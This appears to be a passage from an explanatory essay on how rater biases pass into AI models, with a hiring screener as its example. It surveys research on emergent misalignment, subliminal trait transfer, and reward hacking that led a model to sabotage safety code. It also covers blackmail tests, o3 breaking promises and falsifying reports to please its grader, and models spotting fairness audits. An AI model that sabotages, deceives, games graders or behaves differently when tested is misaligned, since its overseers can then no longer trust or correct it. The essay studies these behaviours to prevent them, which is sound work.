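These studies tested for faults that somebody already suspected. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2025), by Rajiv Movva, Smitha Milli and colleagues, searches for unsuspected ones. The method converts both answers in each pair into embeddings, which are long lists of numbers, and subtracts one from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a type of neural network, then re-expresses each difference as a few active features. A language model describes each feature in words, and a regression estimates how much it affects the raters' choices.

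Across seven collections of ratings, a few features accounted for most of what a black-box reward model could predict. These features varied a good deal by setting. Reddit users liked jokes and informality, while paid annotators marked them down. Visitors to LMArena, a site where the public votes on answers, tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. Reversing the labels on the harmful examples improved safety by 37% without reducing general performance.

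*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) puts similar features inside the reward model, where a developer can see which ones raised a score and change their weights. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, names each feature after reading the passages that activate it. The paper calls features positive if they rise with human preference and negative if they fall. One positive feature covers privacy, respect and responsible communication, but a prejudice that raters shared would also count as positive.

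*Inverse Constitutional AI*, by Arduin Findeis, Timo Kaufmann and colleagues, infers rules from choices. A language model proposes principles that would explain individual ratings, such as "select the response that is more concise". The method merges similar principles, tests how well each one predicts the ratings and keeps the best. Another language model could use this short list to reconstruct the original choices fairly well on several datasets. But quite different lists can reconstruct the same choices about equally well, so Armstrong and Mindermann's problem also applies to principles written in plain English.

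Applied to the firm's ratings, any of these methods might produce the description "prefers applicants with local backgrounds". That could cover both the name penalty and a sensible preference for people who know local building regulations, and deleting the feature would remove both. The firm would need to separate the two by changing only the name in some of the notes. Because the habits are described in words, it could then ask raters about each one in the kind of reflective dialogue described earlier.

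### How a small fault spreads

A small fault that these methods miss may affect a model's behavior beyond the task it was trained on. In *Emergent Misalignment* (February 2025), Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security hole the answer did not mention. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the trained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including the opinion that AI should enslave humans. The original model never did so. The effect was weaker in other models.

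In a control experiment, the user in the training data asked for insecure code for a class on computer security, and training on the same code did not make the model hostile. The broad change therefore depended on what the code implied about whoever wrote it. One theory is that training finds the sort of assistant that would have produced the data, and an assistant that slips security holes into people's programs probably behaves badly in other ways too.

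By this reasoning, a screening model trained on recruiters' notes could learn more than a penalty for certain names. If recruiters reject applicants for their names but write "lacks experience", the notes match what an assistant that invents reasons would write. The model might then invent reasons in notes that have nothing to do with names.

Deleting the bad examples from training data does not always remove the fault. In *Subliminal Learning*, from July 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues made a model favour owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and removed everything except the numbers. A second model trained on those numbers named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. The researchers repeated the experiment with a model that had become hostile after training on insecure code, this time also removing numbers with bad associations, such as 666.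 The model trained on the remaining numbers still picked up some of the hostility.

Their explanation is that two copies of one model respond to training in matching ways. They proved that if both start from the same numerical settings, a small enough training step on the first model's writing, whatever its subject, moves the second model towards the first. The effect mostly disappeared when the two came from different base models. So if the firm asked a language model with a name penalty to write clean example notes, and trained a copy of the same model on them, the copy might pick up the penalty even if every mention of names were removed.

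*Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) reports something similar in a model close to a commercial product. The study covered three traits of a version of Google's Gemini that had gone through supervised fine-tuning only: negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in the fictional test. Filtering out examples showing these traits often worked surprisingly badly. For date confusion and blackmail, the main cause was the "teacher" model that had written the example answers. With some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the answers removed the trait, while dropping those prompts did not. This is an informal research update, and Engels and Nanda still don't know which examples carry the traits. They also list simpler explanations, such as mild cases that the filter misses. Still, the results suggest that the firm should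 ask rested reviewers to rewrite suspect notes rather than delete them, since deletion leaves the rest of the same reviewers' work in place.

### Naming the fault in the training prompt

The security class experiment suggests another remedy. If the prompt already accounts for the bad behaviour, training is less likely to change the model's general character. Two groups developed this idea, called inoculation prompting, in October 2025. The developer adds a request for the fault to each training example, trains on the flawed answers unchanged, and leaves the request out when the model is in use.

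Daniel Tan and colleagues trained a model on answers that were all in Spanish and all in capital letters, with the added instruction "You always speak in Spanish." Without the instruction, the trained model wrote in English but still in capitals, so it had learned the trait that the instruction did not cover. The same technique reduced emergent misalignment and the transmission of traits by subliminal learning. Nevan Wichers and colleagues used it on flattery and on code written to pass only the given tests, among other faults. They found that the more strongly an instruction produced the fault before training, the better it worked.

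An idealized version of the recruiters' case shows why that would be true. Suppose that a model told to mark down foreign-sounding names deducts 0.7 before any training. The deduction in the notes is 0.8, so the model learns only the remaining 0.1 from training, and it still deducts about 0.1 when the firm removes the instruction. With a vague instruction to be a little unfair, the model might deduct only 0.2 before training, which would leave 0.6 to learn.

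*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025 by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a larger test. The researchers let a model learn to cheat on coding tasks that the company had used in real training. The model also began to misbehave elsewhere, and in one setting it tried to sabotage code for safety research 12% of the time. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable reduced the wider misconduct by 75% to 90%, even though the model still cheated in more than 99% of the tasks.

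The method can therefore confine a fault without removing it. It also works only for faults that the developer can name, and it can still lead to undesirable generalization, according to Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, who cite a later study of the problem. If a manager writes "we want people who fit in", the wording might be similar enough to the training instruction to bring the penalty back.

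### Teaching principles and the reasons for them

Kutasov and colleagues started from a description of how the model should behave, which Anthropic calls Claude's constitution, rather than from flawed data like the methods so far. They compared several ways of teaching the constitution to the model and scored each by the average rate of misconduct in three fictional scenarios, which tested for blackmail, sabotage of research, and framing someone for a crime.

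They first generated thousands of scenarios similar to the tests and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on answers in which the assistant did nothing wrong. Misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. Choosing the answers with the company's preference model, which had learned from ratings, worked even worse. They then gave the model an extra instruction when it wrote its answers, for example to be open about uncertainty and to object to unjust rules instead of breaking them, and removed the instruction before training. These answers more often explained the ethics of the choice, and misconduct fell to about 3%.

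| Further training of Claude Sonnet 4 | Misconduct in the three tests |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Good conduct in scenarios like the tests | 15% |
| The same kind of scenario, with better ethical reasoning | about 3% |
| The same, with nearly three times as much data | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | about 1% |
| The same advice without the final rewrite | 19% |

The advice data resembled the tests least and contained about one twenty-eighth as much text as the large set of scenarios. In these conversations, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or evading oversight, and the assistant helped them think it through. Claude drafted and improved each user's problem, answered it, then rewrote the answer with the relevant part of the constitution to refer to. Almost all of the benefit came from that rewrite.

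Kutasov and colleagues conclude that reasons matter more than actions. The evidence fits this conclusion but doesn't isolate the effect of reasons, because the better answers probably also differed from the others in tone and care. In one variant, which reverses inoculation prompting, the researchers put an instruction to stop at nothing in front of highly aligned answers, and misconduct fell further. The model learns more from an answer that resists a fault when the prompt pushes towards it.

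They also trained models on documents about the constitution and on about 12,000 stories in which AI characters behave well and the narrator describes their thinking. None of the stories was about blackmail, but training on a large mixture of the documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In experiments with smaller models, the improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning.

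The firm could do the same with its hiring standards by writing notes that explain what a qualification shows about the work, and advice for managers who are tempted to hire people like themselves. These would take the place of 10,000 notes that happen to ignore names.

### Whether the training carries over

The main known failure is that training can improve a model's behavior on a test without improving it in other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 trained on scenarios like the blackmail test and almost never blackmailed anyone in that test. In situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on such scenarios. Models also described their values differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think, which is another sign of shallow learning.

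Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), at the same company, was gloomier. He wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgement from someone who works with the newest models, whereas Kutasov and colleagues measured how older ones did on particular tests. They had also said that good scores did not rule out failures elsewhere. Later events support Lindsey's view, because Anthropic had used its improved methods on every production model since Opus 4.5, yet he still listed exploits against real people and computer systems, and attempts to hide forbidden actions, among the reasons for his team's work.

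Other evidence is more encouraging. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods to reduce ten faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a held-out test, in long conversations designed to expose the fault, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. OpenAI has reported that reinforcement learning on traits such as truthfulness brought broad improvements. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main results on one open model but got much weaker results on others, perhaps because their training data were not good enough or the newer models had less room to improve.

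These results are easier to reconcile if the outcome depends heavily on how well developers understand a fault beforehand. Chen and colleagues chose faults that public tests already measured. The name penalty is a similar fault, since the firm knows its size and can test for it with pairs of résumés. Lindsey's remark about character applies to a general disposition to treat applicants fairly, which is harder to define.

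### Learning to please the grader

Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to work out what its grader will reward and do that, even when the user or developer wants something else. Højmark and colleagues call this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves just like one that does what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards the intended behavior.

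Their method separates the two. They train two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty. The other copy's documents reverse the two. The documents never describe how an AI system behaves, so neither copy can simply imitate them. If *R* is the rate of some behaviour, the effect of the grader is

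$$\Delta = \operatorname{logit} R_{\text{grader for}} - \operatorname{logit} R_{\text{grader against}}, \qquad \operatorname{logit} p = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A positive *Δ* means that the model favors the grader. The researchers first tested the method on models they had trained to please a known party. The method usually identified that party, but a model trained to please users slightly favored the grader in three of four tests.

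They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run meant to improve capabilities, with no safety training. In one test, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but can finish its coding task only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Breaks promise if grader rewards completion | Breaks promise if grader rewards honesty | *Δ* |
|---|---|---|---|
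| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late version also falsified reports much more readily when it had learned that the grader rewarded completion. In tests of trivial choices, such as which quotation marks to use in code, the grader's influence grew over the run, while the relative influence of users, leadership and a fictional European law changed little. The growth was clear in two of the four main coding tests and uncertain in the other two. Models trained to cheat were also more sensitive to the grader. In one, the average shift towards the grader's preferences rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

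These figures do not describe the released o3, which had further training, but they show how correcting the ratings can go wrong. If the firm's reviewers give low marks to notes that mention an applicant's origin, the model may learn to satisfy them by leaving origin out of its notes while still penalizing applicants for it.

More varied training is the usual way to make a lesson carry over to new situations, and Kutasov and colleagues found that adding variety to safety exercises helped somewhat. But Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more common during reinforcement learning, and it predicts that, with a fixed amount of computing, variety favours strategies that work in every environment. Pleasing the grader is such a strategy, so better scores after varied training could come from better values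 or from better guesses about the grader.

### Whose endorsement a written principle records

A written principle at least makes a standard explicit, but the standard is that of whoever wrote it. Anthropic wrote Claude's constitution. In the experiments by Kutasov and colleagues, Claude also wrote the scenarios and wrote and revised the answers, so the training data reflect one company's principles as interpreted by one of its models. Neither users nor the people who wrote the pretraining text had to agree to these principles. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. The resulting public constitution shared only about half of its ideas with the one Anthropic wrote.

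The principles recovered by inverse constitutional AI have the opposite defect, because they summarize what raters chose, whether or not anyone would defend it. At the firm, a summary of the recruiters' ratings might include "prefer familiar names", while the hiring manual requires equal treatment. A lawyer may have written the manual, and recruiters may have signed it without reading it, so it is weak evidence of what they endorse. Comparing the two documents is still useful, because each mismatch is a habit to ask the recruiters about. The comparison would miss a prejudice hidden in a principle that appears in both, such as "choose people who will fit in", so the firm would have to ask what recruiters take that phrase to mean.

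## Testing whether the trained model has copied the fault

A screening program may penalize applicants for their origins without mentioning those origins in its notes, so the firm has to change the name on an application and see whether the decision changes. This correspondence experiment is far easier to run on a program than on employers, but the result can depend on how the firm asks the question. The firm should therefore fix the details of the test before it sees any results.

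### Planning the test

The firm builds pairs of files for each habit it decided to refuse to copy. It also includes a standard it wants to keep, because a screener could treat all names alike by rejecting everybody.

| What the firm tests | What differs within a pair | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Name penalty | A familiar or a foreign-sounding name | Same decision |
| Proxy for the name | The applicant's district | Same decision |
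| Late rejections | The hour at which the file arrives | Same decision |
| False belief about a degree | A local or a foreign degree, both accredited | Same decision |
| Endorsed norm | Relevant experience or none | The experienced applicant does better |

Next, the firm decides how large a gap counts as failure. In the idealized example of inoculation prompting, the screener still deducted 0.1 for a foreign-sounding name after training. That lowers the shortlisting rate for applicants of quality 1 from 73% to 71%, so 200 of every 10,000 such applicants would lose an interview. The firm could reasonably set its limit at 2 percentage points in either direction.

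Evaluators should plant a fault of known size to check that their test can find it. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) added artificial gaps to rankings of medical patients. Its analysis measured a planted gap of 0.50 as 0.48, but could not reliably distinguish a gap of 0.10 from zero.

### How many pairs the test needs

Most pairs reveal nothing about a gap, because both files get the same decision. Let *b* be the number of pairs in which only the applicant with the familiar name gets through, and *c* the number in which only the other one does. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired decisions, calculates

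$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}$$

A value above 3.84 means that so uneven a split would happen less than 5% of the time if names made no difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of size *d*, the firm needs roughly

$$n \approx \frac{7.84\,\psi}{d^2}$$

pairs, where *ψ* is the share of pairs in which the two decisions differ. That share was 5.8% for one of the models that Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested on résumés. With *ψ* at 0.058 and *d* at 0.02, the firm needs about 1,140 pairs. The table shows what it could expect to see if the true gap were 2 points.

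| Pairs tested | Only the familiar name gets through | Only the foreign-sounding name gets through | *χ*² | Margin of error on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 2 | 0.17 | ±4.7 points |
| 1,140 | 44 | 22 | 6.7 | ±1.4 points |

When a fair coin is tossed six times, the split is four to two or more uneven 69% of the time, so the small test would usually miss the fault. Even if it showed no gap, the true gap could be nearly 5 points in either direction.

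The firm should therefore pass the screener only if the whole margin of error lies between −2 and 2 points. This rule is stricter than requiring only that the test find no gap. With 1,140 pairs, a perfectly fair screener would pass about 60% of the time, and raising that to 80% takes about 1,520 pairs. The pairs also have to come from many résumés and posts, because a thousand pairs of names on one résumé would mostly show how the screener treats that résumé.

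### A gap that changed direction

An early audit of language models in lending, *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Bias in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2024), found a large racial gap. The researchers took 1,000 real American mortgage applications, made six versions of each by combining two races with three credit scores, and asked OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo for a decision and an interest rate on each version.

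The model recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants than for identical white ones, and suggested interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher. A Black applicant would have needed a credit score about 120 points higher to have the same chance of approval. The approval gap was 13.3 percentage points for applicants with low credit scores. Telling the model to "use no bias" eliminated the approval gap and reduced the difference in interest rates to 0.14 percentage points.

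The prompts stated each applicant's race, which a lender would be unlikely to do, so these figures don't measure discrimination in actual lending. They do show why asking a model whether it is fair can't replace testing it. When Bowen and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would discriminate, it said it relied on objective criteria.

Gao and colleagues gave 24,024 pairs of job applications to each of 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. The oldest, GPT-3.5 Turbo, favoured white-sounding names by 2.12 points, about the same as the average gap Kline and colleagues found among large American employers. None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured white-sounding names. Seven clearly favoured Black-sounding names, by 0.6 to 3.0 points, and two more did so by amounts that could be due to chance, given how many models the researchers tested. Ten of the 12 newer models with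 results on gender favoured women, one of them by 5.8 points.

Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training caused the change. Only one of the models dates from 2023, so the evidence for a trend over time is thin, but the newer models' results show that a gap can run the other way. A firm that wrote thousands of training notes to remove the 0.8 gap could overshoot too, and would miss this if it tested only for a penalty against foreign-sounding names.

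### Adding realistic details

A screening model can pass a simple test and fail in the setting where the firm will use it. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found almost no gap in interview rates when they used simple hiring prompts that included an instruction against bias. When they added a company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12%, always in favour of Black and female candidates.

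The details interacted in ways that would be hard to predict. Given a description of Meta, three leading models of the time developed racial gaps of 6% to 9%. The gaps disappeared when the models had to reason in writing before they answered, then returned when the researchers added the top-10% rule. Removing the passages about diversity from Meta's description made little difference. The firm therefore has to test the screener with the prompt, job advertisements and cut-off that it will use, and repeat the test if any of them changes.

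Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision when the demographic signals changed. None of the model's written explanations mentioned race or gender.

Removing names did not solve the problem either. When the researchers anonymized résumés and added membership of a college's alumni network, models favoured candidates from historically Black colleges. The most effective remedy changed the model's internal activations. The researchers found the direction that separates the two groups, then moved every résumé to the midpoint along it. If one group averages 3 on this scale and the other −1, every résumé gets a 1. This reduced the gap to under 2.5% in every test, including the one with colleges, but lowered scores on a test of general knowledge by up to 3.7 points. The method requires access to the model's internals, which a firm that rents a model usually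 does not have.

In a test of mortgage decisions, neighbourhood acted as a proxy for race or ethnicity and produced large gaps against minorities. Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, showed four small open models 8,373 applications that lenders had denied. Each model saw every application twice, once with its original neighbourhood, which had a large Black, Hispanic or Asian population, and once with a mostly white neighbourhood of similar relative income in the same metropolitan area. Three of the models denied the version with the original neighbourhood significantly more often. The largest gap was 20.6 percentage points, for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York.

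The fourth model, Mistral 7B, made nearly the same decisions for both versions. But when it denied both, it usually gave more reasons for denying the applicant in the minority neighbourhood, who would then appear to have more to fix before reapplying. Instructions against bias did not reliably reduce the gaps in any of the models, and sometimes widened them.

The prompts stated the percentage of minority residents in each neighbourhood, which is a more obvious clue than a postcode. The applications were also ones real lenders had turned down, so the gaps may differ for ordinary applicants. Still, the firm should vary districts as well as names, and compare its screener's notes on each pair as well as the decisions.

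### When the test looks like a test

A model may respond differently to two files that differ only in the name, because the pair looks like an audit. In *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026), 14 models divided $10,000 among people asking for financial help. When the requests were identical except for the names, the models mostly split the money equally, and the racial gap was $36. The gap was $121 when the requests also told different stories, which made the comparison less obvious. The models favoured minorities when they rated requests one at a time, but ranked some minority groups lower when they compared requests side by side.

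Vohra and Ravikiran checked whether this reversal occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. In hiring, they had enough data to rule out a ranking penalty as large as the biggest Lukk reported, but in lending and triage they did not.

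The researchers also asked the models what the requests had been for. When the files were identical except for the names, the models described the request as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. For disguised tests, in which the files also differed in quality, they did so only 2% of the time. That figure rose to 70% when the question listed "fairness test" among several possible answers, but the models chose that answer even more often for files with no demographic contrast. A firm that wants to know whether its screening model recognized a test should therefore ask an open-ended question.

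The models ranked all the candidates equally in every obvious test. They may have detected the test and behaved well, but they also ranked candidates equally when the files differed only in a hobby. Equal ranks are sensible for nearly identical files, so Vohra and Ravikiran could not tell the two explanations apart.

The firm can avoid the problem by hiding the comparison. It could put four résumés of different quality in a batch and rotate the names across batches, so that every résumé carries each kind of name equally often. It should also rotate the order, because in the disguised rankings, being listed first helped a candidate at least as much as any demographic difference the researchers measured.

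### Faults missing from the list

A test detects only the faults it was designed to measure. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared ten open models before and after post-training, which is all the training that follows pretraining. After post-training, the models judged qualifications better but were 3.6% less likely to call back older applicants. A firm that tested only for race and gender bias would have missed the age bias.

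The models' decisions also became more alike. The share of applicants whom every model rejected rose from 5.6% to 17.3%, and it ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across demographic groups. The firm can't detect this harm by testing its own screener, because the harm arises when many employers use similar screeners.

A model's age bias can also differ for men and women. In research described by Stanford University (2025), ChatGPT wrote résumés for imaginary applicants and then rated them. It portrayed the women as younger and less experienced, and gave older men the highest ratings. Testing for age and gender bias only separately could miss such a pattern.

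Models can even develop prejudices that no demonstrator had. *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes language models that formed new stereotypes while acting as recruiters. The models played a game in which they filled 40 vacancies in an imaginary city, choosing each time among applicants from four invented groups, such as the Tufa and the Weki. After each choice, they learned whether the new employee had succeeded. Applicants from every group had a 90% chance of success in every job.

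The jobs fell into four types, represented by doctors, lawyers, childcare aides and janitors. The researchers measured how far the models sorted groups into types of job with

$$SI = H(U) - \overline{H(p_g)}$$

where *H* is entropy, a measure of how evenly something is spread. *H*(*U*) is its value when a group's jobs are spread evenly over the four types, and the second term is the average for the groups' actual jobs. The index is 0 if every group is spread evenly and 2 if each group does only one type of job.

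| Who assigns the jobs | Index |
|---|---|
| Fair random assignment | 0.25 |
| People | 0.84 |
| Leading models of 2025, on average | 1.39 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 |

If a model tried a Tufa as a doctor and the choice worked, it tended to choose Tufas as doctors again and learned little about the other groups. Different groups ended up in different jobs each time the game was played, so the stereotypes came mostly from early luck, not from the training text. Newer and larger models sorted the groups into jobs more strongly than their predecessors. In a version where the groups actually differed, the two models tested identified the best group for a type of job only 26.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

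Asking the models to be fair helped somewhat. Adding diversity to the goal they had to maximize worked much better and brought almost all of them below the level of random assignment. Wu and colleagues warn that the diversity goal can lower the overall success rate if groups differ for reasons such as education. Giving the models relevant facts about each applicant also helped.

The usual paired test would miss this fault if the firm ran it on a fresh copy of the screener. If the screener will remember how its choices turn out, the firm should first give it a long series of invented outcomes unrelated to applicants' names, then run the paired test.

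### A lender that could not see race

Outcomes can reveal errors that a paired test can't detect. In *A Profit-Based Measure of Lending Discrimination*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues studied 79,251 three-year personal loans that an American online lender made in 2019. The lender's system didn't use race or gender, so changing either would never have changed its decision.

The researchers applied Becker's outcome test to interest rates. If the lender earns more from one group, it is charging that group too much for the risk. Because interest rates are supposed to reflect each borrower's risk, the researchers could compare average returns without having to find the marginal borrowers. They measured profit by the internal rate of return, the yearly discount rate at which the repayments are worth exactly the sum lent. For example, a $100 loan repaid with a single payment of $108 a year later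 returns 8%.

| Borrowers | Yearly return |
|---|---|
| White, Hispanic and Asian | 8.3% to 8.8% |
| Black | 7.7% |
| Men | 8.3% |
| Women | 9.1% |

Black borrowers and men therefore got relatively good terms, while women got relatively poor ones. Black borrowers and men were among the riskiest groups, and the lender's target returns for them were among the highest. This counts against one explanation Coots and colleagues considered, that the lender had deliberately accepted lower returns from safer groups. Differences in how people shop for loans did not explain the gaps either.

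The likely cause was error in the lender's risk model. The researchers could not see its scores, so they built a similar model from the same inputs. Their model underestimated how often Black borrowers would default and overestimated how often women would. The lender's interest rates also fit this explanation, because at any given rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women less often than men.

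Including race and gender in the model would correct these errors. The researchers estimated that approvals would then fall by about 3 points for Black applicants and rise by about 1.5 points for women, while interest rates for Black borrowers would rise by 0.8 points. But American lending law forbids decisions based on race or gender, so the lender can't make this correction.

The profit test can miss discrimination too. A lender would pass if it turned away minority applicants at random but charged fair rates to those it accepted. The researchers also had to infer race and gender from names and other information. But their test measured how real loans turned out, unlike the audits that used invented applicants. A firm could compare its employees' later performance in a similar way.

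### Testing after release and the law

The firm should repeat the whole test whenever it changes the model, the prompt or the cut-off, and at regular intervals in between. It needs pairs that nobody has used for training. It can also slip disguised pairs into the live queue, as long as no invented applicant takes a real applicant's place.

Some employers and lenders have a legal duty to check their systems. Gao and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act classes recruitment systems as high-risk, which means they require conformity assessments and ongoing monitoring. The Act also classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Its duties take effect in stages, so a firm has to check which ones already apply to it.

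New York City's Local Law 144 has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023. General US discrimination law also applies to them. In June 2026, a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells screening software to large employers, must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black, female and older applicants.

Freddie Mac issued mandatory rules on the use of AI in American mortgages in December 2025, and Fannie Mae followed in April 2026. Agarwal and colleagues report that both sets of rules require lenders to document and oversee their AI systems. According to Coots and colleagues, courts have interpreted federal lending law as forbidding some neutral practices that disadvantage a protected group, unless the lender can justify them by creditworthiness.

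Auditors of lenders most often compare groups' approval rates, and the same can be done in hiring. Unlike the paired test, this comparison does not isolate the effect of an applicant's name. In the earlier example of the well-known internship, the recruiter ignored names but shortlisted applicants with foreign-sounding names 0.74 times as often as the others. If applicants with foreign-sounding names were better qualified by exactly 0.8, a screener that had copied the whole penalty would shortlist both groups at the same rate.
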